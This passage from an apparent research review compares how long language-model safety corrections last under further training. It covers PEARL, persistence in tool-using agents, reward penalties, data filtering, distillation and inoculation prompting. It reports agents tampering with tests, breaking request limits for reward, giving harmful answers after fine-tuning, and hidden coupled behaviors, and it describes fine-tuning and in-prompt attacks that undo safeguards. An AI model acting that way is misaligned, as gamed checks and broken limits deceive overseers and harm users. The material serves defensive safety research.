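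The result also depends on the kind of retraining. EleutherAI found that reinforcement learning barely taught Qwen 3 models to hack unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. After supervised fine-tuning on examples of hacking, a Qwen model and a GPT-OSS model each found about 35% of new exploit types when asked to look for them. Without being asked, the GPT-OSS model exploited about 25% of the tests and the Qwen model less than 5%. An audit that used only ordinary prompts would have missed most of the exploits the Qwen model could find.

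## Which corrections last longest under further training?

Researchers can compare corrections by giving each corrected model the same further training and measuring how much of the behavior comes back. The results depend largely on what the correction changed. Some corrections change only how a model answers from a clean start. Others teach the model to recover from a bad start, keep penalizing the behavior while the model learns new tasks, or prevent the model from learning the ability.

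### Practicing recovery from bad answers

He et al. made the most direct comparison, using their hint-following and insecure-code models. They trained the hint-following model on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 80% of which included a hint, such as a professor's endorsement or a line of grading code, that pointed to a wrong option. In the example answers, the model reasons normally, notices the hint partway through and follows it. This training raised the hint-following rate of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B from 26.1% to 70.3%. The rate is the share of questions that the model answers correctly without the hint but answers with the hinted option when the hint is there.

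Developers can correct this model with examples that target the hints. The insecure-code model gives harmful answers without any particular cue, so they have to correct it with general safety data.

A partly corrected model rarely starts a bad answer, so ordinary GRPO gives it little practice at recovering from one. He and colleagues' method, Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (PEARL), supplies that practice:

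1. Before the correction, the researchers collect answers from the misbehaving model and store the bad ones.
2. They can then give the model a short round of SFT on good answers, although this step is optional.
3. During reinforcement learning, the model starts some answers from scratch. It starts others from the opening of a stored bad answer, cut off at a random point.
4. It writes several continuations from each starting point, and a grader scores only the part that the model has just written.

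PEARL calculates advantages as GRPO does, but separately for each starting point. For the coding agent, a stored answer might be a transcript in which it has opened the test file and started to change an expected value. Suppose the current agent continues from there four times. It tampers in three and gets a reward of −1 for each. In the fourth, it restores the test and repairs the program, which gets +1. The recovery then has an advantage of +1.73, and each case of tampering has −0.58. These advantages make recovery more likely, whereas the same numbers made tampering more likely in the first GRPO example.

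The table gives GPT-OSS-20B's rate of cue-following after each correction and after two kinds of later training.

| Correction | Right after correction | After 6,000 reasoning examples | After 2,000 cue-following examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

PEARL ended with the lowest rate of cue-following in both tests, but mainly because it started lower. Training on unrelated reasoning examples roughly doubled the odds of cue-following in all three models. Training on cue-following examples multiplied the odds by about 14 after PEARL and by 8 or 9 after the other methods. On this task, PEARL seems to have suppressed the behavior more than the other methods did, without making it harder to relearn.

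The results for harmful answers are more favorable to PEARL. For this test, the researchers first gave the GRPO and PEARL models a short round of SFT. They also trained the original GPT-OSS-20B, which had no earlier training on insecure code, on the same new examples.

| Model | Harmful answers before further training | After 2,000 insecure-code examples | After 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |
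| Corrected with SFT | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Corrected with GRPO | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Corrected with PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

All three corrected models picked up the behavior more slowly than the original model did, which is the opposite of savings. This shows that a correction can slow relearning more than any remaining trace of the old behavior speeds it up. It doesn't show that the corrections erased the old behavior, because the original model had not received the extra safety data.

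The model's practice at writing its own recoveries seems to matter to PEARL's result, since seeing bad openings alone did not produce it. He and colleagues also used SFT to train a model on the same openings, each followed by a fixed sentence of regret and a good answer. After 18,000 insecure-code examples, that model gave harmful answers 12.5% of the time, close to the rate for ordinary SFT.

PEARL also uses up to three times as many outputs per prompt as GRPO. In a comparison that gave both methods the same number of outputs and omitted the initial SFT, GRPO produced about 12 harmful answers out of 800 (1.5%) after 18,000 examples, while PEARL produced about one (0.12%). Much of GRPO's disadvantage in the table may therefore come from having fewer outputs.

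GPT-4o-mini graded answers during PEARL training and also judged the final results, so PEARL might have taught the model to score well with that particular judge. A different judge, a large Qwen model, rated 0.5% of answers harmful after PEARL and 13.3% after SFT. On 48 new questions, the rates were 2.0% and 10.4%.

SFT's correction held up better than PEARL's in one case, on the smaller Qwen3-4B. Both models followed cues about 7.5% of the time after training on 500 cue-following examples, but after 2,000 the SFT model followed them much less often. The researchers attribute this to SFT's examples, which targeted the hints directly. Training on the reasoning data also raised PEARL's rate more, from 1.6% to 4.0%, while SFT's rose from 3.9% to 4.5%. A developer who can identify exactly what triggers a behavior may not need PEARL, which is more expensive.

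These experiments used only SFT for the later training, so they don't test on-policy reinforcement learning under a reward that favors the behavior. In the two-option model under plain policy gradient, a behavior that starts at 2.0% takes about 2.7 times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 5.9%. PEARL's deeper suppression might therefore delay the behavior's return. But if tampering still passes the tests, the new reward will also favor continuing to tamper after a bad start, and the agent may unlearn how to recover from one.

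### An agent that stayed safe

Safety training lasted unusually well in a study of tool-using agents. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, first to be safe and then to be helpful. On average, 84% of the safety gain remained after the second stage.

The tasks came from ToolEmu, a set of 144 jobs in which a language model simulates the tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but easy to carry out dangerously. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't say what the new dose should be. Before safety training, a Qwen agent guessed a dose and changed the patient's record, but after training it asked for the dose.

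Other language models scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness. Plaut measured persistence with the average safety scores S of three versions of each model:

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}$$

Persistence is the share of the score gap between the safety-only and helpfulness-only models that remains when a model is trained for safety and then for helpfulness. If the helpfulness-only model scored 1.5 and the safety-only model 2.5, a final model with 84% persistence would score 2.34. A persistence of 0% would mean that helpfulness training had erased the effect of the earlier safety training. The baseline is the model trained only for helpfulness, not the model the developers released. Persistence ranged from 64% to 105% across individual models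 and settings, and the values above 100% are probably noise.

Both stages used DPO on a fixed dataset, so the training was off-policy. Plaut had 27 models attempt all the tasks, producing 3,888 transcripts, then paired attempts at the same task whose scores differed by at least 2 points. Each model trained on half the tasks and was tested on the other half. The test used a different scoring model from the one used in training, which makes it less likely that the agents had only learned what one scoring model rates highly.

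Several differences from chat studies could explain the result. In those studies, safety usually means refusing a harmful request, which makes the response less helpful. In ToolEmu, an agent that asks a sensible question or offers clear options can score 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness. Plaut suggests that safety training may already have brought the agents close to a good strategy for helpfulness, so the second stage had little to change. The data may also have done little to raise or lower safety directly, since the two scores were almost unrelated across the transcripts.

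The original models also behaved unsafely on these tasks, despite their developers' safety training. The correction that lasted was new and was made on the same kind of task as the later training, so the result doesn't show that ordinary chat safety training would last in an agent.

Plaut also raises a simpler explanation, that the helpfulness training was ineffective. It raised helpfulness only slightly, and a weak second stage would leave most of the first stage's effects in place. When Plaut reversed the order, safety training removed nearly all the gains in helpfulness, with an average persistence of 11% or 4% depending on the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference model. In the original order, that penalty kept the model close to its safety-trained version during the second stage, which may have helped safety last. Plaut replies that the first stage had the same kind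 of penalty and still changed the models substantially.

Across all the training setups, models whose safety improved more tended to lose more helpfulness, even when they were trained on both scores at once.

### Continuing the correction during later training

Developers who control the later training can keep correcting the agent during it, rather than rely on an earlier correction. The simplest way is to mix old safety examples into the new data. Intrinsic fear used the same principle, keeping examples of danger in the training data permanently.

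Mixing in a small amount of old data may not preserve a correction if the new data directly oppose it. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) added about 30 examples from each model's original instruction training to the data for later fine-tuning. Two safety-trained models with 1.7 billion parameters still complied with more than 75% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmful answers. Guo and colleagues had repaired a correction with only 10 safety examples, but that correction had been damaged by training on harmless data.

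A second approach changes the updates themselves. If u is a direction in the space of weights that matters for safety, scaled to length 1, developers can remove the part of a new task's gradient g that lies along it:

$$\tilde{g} = g - (g \cdot u)\,u$$

When training removes from each update the directions that matter for safety, a small step along what remains leaves safety unchanged to a first approximation. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead removed from each safety update the directions that mattered for general abilities, so that safety training would damage those abilities less. Adding this removal to SFT followed by DPO raised the average improvement across their safety and general tests from 34.0% to 42.7% on a Qwen model, and from 19.7% to 33.0% on a Llama model.

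Those results show that the operation can reduce interference between two kinds of training, but they don't test whether safety would survive later task training. By Springer and colleagues' argument about curved paths, an update that avoids sensitive directions now can still lead into them later. Sun and colleagues recalculate the protected directions at intervals, which should help but requires extra gradient calculations. Bach and colleagues' filter for large gradients needs no safety data, but it reduced the damage without eliminating it.

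The third approach is to keep penalizing the behavior. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on tasks in which breaking a stated rule earned more reward than any honest strategy. In one task, the agent completes computing jobs and may send only a limited number of requests to an outside service. The service accepts requests beyond that limit, and the extra requests get real work done, so breaking the limit raises the reward.

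Shen trained one copy of the model on the task reward R alone. A second copy lost a fixed amount λ if it broke a rule at any point in the task, even if it later put things right:

$$R_{\text{safe}} = R - \lambda\,I, \qquad I = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the agent broke a rule} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

As in the break-even rule for penalizing tampering, λ has to exceed the extra reward that breaking the rules can earn. The table shows results from 48 attempts by each model at each version of the task.

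| Outside-request task | Original model | Task reward only | Task reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Broke it and earned more than any honest strategy could | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Average work done under the limit | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Average work done with a higher limit | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Both trained models started from the original one, so the drop from 75.0% to 8.3% compares two separate runs. It shows that a penalty can keep training from strengthening an unwanted behavior, but not that it can correct one the model has already learned. When Shen continued training a model that had already learned to break rules, profitable violations became less common with the penalty than without it, but they didn't disappear.

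The penalty reduced legitimate work only slightly. With a higher limit, the agent trained with the penalty did nearly as much work as the agent trained on reward alone, and more than the original agent. With the lower limit, it did much less than the reward-only agent, but part of the reward-only agent's output depended on requests it wasn't allowed to make.

The penalty's effect also carried over to 32 new tasks in which the rules for evidence changed midway. The agent trained with the penalty finished safely in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 53.1% for the agent trained on reward alone. Both agents completed all the actual work.

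Shen did not report removing the penalty and continuing to train on the task reward, which would show how long the correction lasts once the penalty is gone. In a separate result without a penalty, profitable violations on the outside-request task reached 97.9% after 128 updates, even though only 25% of the training tasks rewarded rule-breaking. Developers who enforce a rule on most tasks may therefore see the behavior return because of the tasks where they don't enforce it.

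Shen's simulated environment also kept an exact record of every violation, whereas a real monitor would miss some.

### Leaving the knowledge out

If a model never learns something, it has to learn it from the beginning in later training rather than recover it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by removing documents related to biological weapons from the training data, then training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch.

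Their filter works in two stages. A keyword list clears more than 90% of documents using almost no computation, and a small classifier then checks the rest. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the keywords flagged, about 8% of the total. The models trained on filtered data showed much less knowledge of the subject and no loss in other abilities.

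The filtered models also resisted learning the material through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the best corrections applied after pretraining could withstand. Those corrections included circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, and a version of it that adds disturbances to the network's internal state during training to bring out hidden abilities and train against them.

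O'Brien and colleagues did not test TAR, a well-known tamper-resistant training method in which developers simulate fine-tuning attacks and train the model to withstand them. They considered TAR resource-intensive and delicate, and cited earlier studies in which it resisted real fine-tuning attacks poorly and damaged the model's fluency and other skills.

Filtering failed when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt, as a search tool might, because the models could then use it. Circuit breaking helped against this, but none of the defenses withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with putting the information in the prompt.

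Developers can go further and train a model against a subject during its initial training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the most strongly medical documents, which made up 20% of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting a sample of the removed documents. To measure resistance to relearning, they counted how many tokens of medical research papers each model had to train on before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

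| Model with about 1 billion parameters | Medical tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then unlearning after pretraining | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual medical words | 0.23 million |
| Filtering, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

Suppression during pretraining took about 20 times as much fine-tuning to undo as filtering alone, up from 3 times in a model with 113 million parameters. The advantage may keep growing with model size, though the researchers used a weaker setting for the largest model. General text prediction worsened only very slightly. Performance in biology, the subject closest to medicine, fell more than in other subjects but much less than in medicine.

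Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, so a determined user could easily supply that much text. Filtering also looks much weaker here than in O'Brien and colleagues' study, but the two studies used different tests. Predicting the next word of a medical paper depends partly on style and common vocabulary, which a model can probably learn faster than the specialist facts their study tested.

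Most developers who find a problem have already trained their model and don't want to start again. Lee and colleagues propose distillation, which trains a new network to copy an existing model's outputs and takes less compute than starting over. A model that has an ability can learn to imitate one that never had it and still relearn the ability quickly. But a network that started from random weights and learned to imitate the same outputs relearned the ability about as slowly as the model it had copied.

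When an unlearned model was distilled into a new one, the new model relearned the ability more slowly than the unlearned model did, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The new model learns only from the unlearned model's outputs, so it does not inherit the representation of the ability that remains in the old weights.

Training a fresh copy is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old network instead of replacing it. They mixed random noise N into the unlearned weights and then used distillation to repair the damage:

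$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here β sets the scale of the noise. Setting α to 0 leaves the network unchanged, and setting it to 1 replaces every weight. More damage made the removal last longer but took more computation to repair. At its strongest setting, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the computation. The main experiments used small models and abilities such as Korean and multiplication, and each test of relearning lasted 500 steps.

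Distillation is less certain to remove a behavior such as test tampering. If the corrected agent still tampers with tests in some of its outputs, a copy trained on them can inherit the habit unless the developers remove those outputs first. GPT-5.5 inherited its habit of mentioning goblins in this way.

### Training a model to check itself

Removing bad examples doesn't guarantee good behavior, because a model can combine harmless facts in harmful ways. Li and colleagues showed this in an invented medical world where each drug leads to some outcome. In that world, it is considered safe to say that a drug causes heart failure, since patients need to know about side effects, but harmful to tell someone which drug to use to cause it.

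Researchers trained a small model without any of the harmful statements and taught it to refuse harmful requests. After further training on a harmless task, the model still answered 43.2% of those requests, having inferred the harmful direction from the safe one. Removing every mention of a dangerous outcome nearly eliminated these answers but lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73.5% to 53.9%.

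Their alternative is to add safety judgments to the pretraining text. About every hundred words, a classifier inserts a short note on whether the passage is safe and, if not, what kind of harm it involves. A note that the passage is unsafe also ends the document, so the model learns to stop after writing one. In the invented world, this method reduced the rate of harmful answers after further training to 2.2%, with 75.0% accuracy on safe questions.

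Li and colleagues then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on real web text. It complied with almost no harmful requests after fine-tuning on mathematics, and with 7% after fine-tuning on harmful answers. When the notes were added only after pretraining, the habit also survived training on harmless data, but training on harmful answers quickly erased it.

The good results depended on the developer controlling the later training. The researchers mixed in about 30 old examples and changed the prompt format so that each answer began with a safety check. Without these two measures, compliance rose to 20.75% after training on the mathematics data and 79.5% after training on the harmful answers. The method therefore suits a company that offers fine-tuning as a service better than one that publishes its weights. It also requires labeling the whole pretraining set.

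The start of training may not be the best time to introduce a correction. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) fine-tuned its models on mathematics and then tested their safety. With ordinary text generation, models did best when safety data was introduced about 20% of the way through pretraining. With a procedure that steers the model toward safer continuations, they did best when it was introduced at the beginning. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, starting later made medical knowledge harder to restore but, in larger models, did more damage to related subjects.

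Pretraining can also affect how a model behaves after ordinary safety training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added text that portrayed AI systems positively to some models' pretraining data. These models were still better aligned than the comparison models after both groups received the same SFT and DPO. That later training included many safety examples, which also encouraged aligned behavior, so the result doesn't show whether the effect survives training on opposing data.

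### Keeping a behavior from being learned

In inoculation prompting, developers train a model on data that contain an unwanted behavior and add an instruction that asks for that behavior. They leave the instruction out when people use the model. Training then puts less pressure on the model to change how it behaves without the instruction.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested this by training a model on answers that were both in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included an instruction to answer in Spanish, the model learned to write in capitals but mostly did not learn to answer in Spanish without being asked. Similarly, developers might tell a coding agent during training that it is allowed to edit the tests, so that it is less likely to edit them when it has not been told this.

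He and colleagues tested how well the protection from inoculation lasts. They trained GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code with an instruction to act as a malicious assistant. When tested without the instruction, the model gave harmful answers 3.4% of the time. After training on 18,000 more examples of insecure code, it did so 16.2% of the time, slightly worse than after SFT. The original model reached 26.5% after training on the same examples, so inoculation gave some protection against later training.

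Inoculation, unlearning and targeted SFT all require developers to know which behavior to look for. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) show how a behavior can stay hidden. They trained models on documents about a fictional character who explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from keeping their friends. The models showed neither behavior afterwards. When then trained only to explain science in the duck's style, they also began urging users to let their friendships go, which models that had not been trained on the documents did not do.

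Across three such characters and two models, the second behavior appeared in 23% to 93% of answers. Unlearning it in advance could prevent this, but a developer who tested the model's current behavior would not have found it.

The methods were tested in very different ways, so their results can't be used to rank them. The first four rows of the table are the easiest to compare because they come from the same experiment.

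| Method | Later training | Result | Main cost or requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on safe answers | 18,000 insecure-code examples | Harmful answers rose from 3.8% to 14.8% | A set of good example answers |
| GRPO after a short round of SFT | Same | Rose from 3.2% to 6.3% | Repeated sampling and a reliable grader |
| PEARL after a short round of SFT | Same | Rose from 1.0% to 1.7% | Up to three times GRPO's outputs, and stored bad answers |
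| Inoculation prompting | Same | Rose from 3.4% to 16.2% | Knowing the behavior before the original training |
| Safety DPO for tool-using agents | DPO for helpfulness | 84% of the safety gain remained | Some loss of helpfulness |
| Penalty kept in the reward | GRPO with the penalty still active | 8.3% broke the limit, against 75.0% without the penalty | An accurate record of violations |
| Removing conflicting gradients | No test of safety under later task training | Less damage to general abilities from safety training | Regular extra gradient calculations |
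| Filtering pretraining data | Up to 300 million tokens on the removed subject | Resisted relearning, but failed when the prompt supplied the information | Under 1% of training computation, plus a new pretraining run |
| Filtering with suppression during pretraining | Medical research papers | Took 2.09 million tokens to undo, against 0.10 million for filtering alone | A new pretraining run and some loss in related subjects |
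| Unlearning, added noise and distillation | 500 steps on the removed material | At best, relearned as slowly as a model retrained on filtered data | 60% to 80% of the computation for retraining |
| Safety notes in pretraining | Mathematics, or harmful answers | Complied with about 0% and 7% of harmful requests, or 20.75% and 79.5% without control of later training and prompts | Labeling the whole pretraining set |
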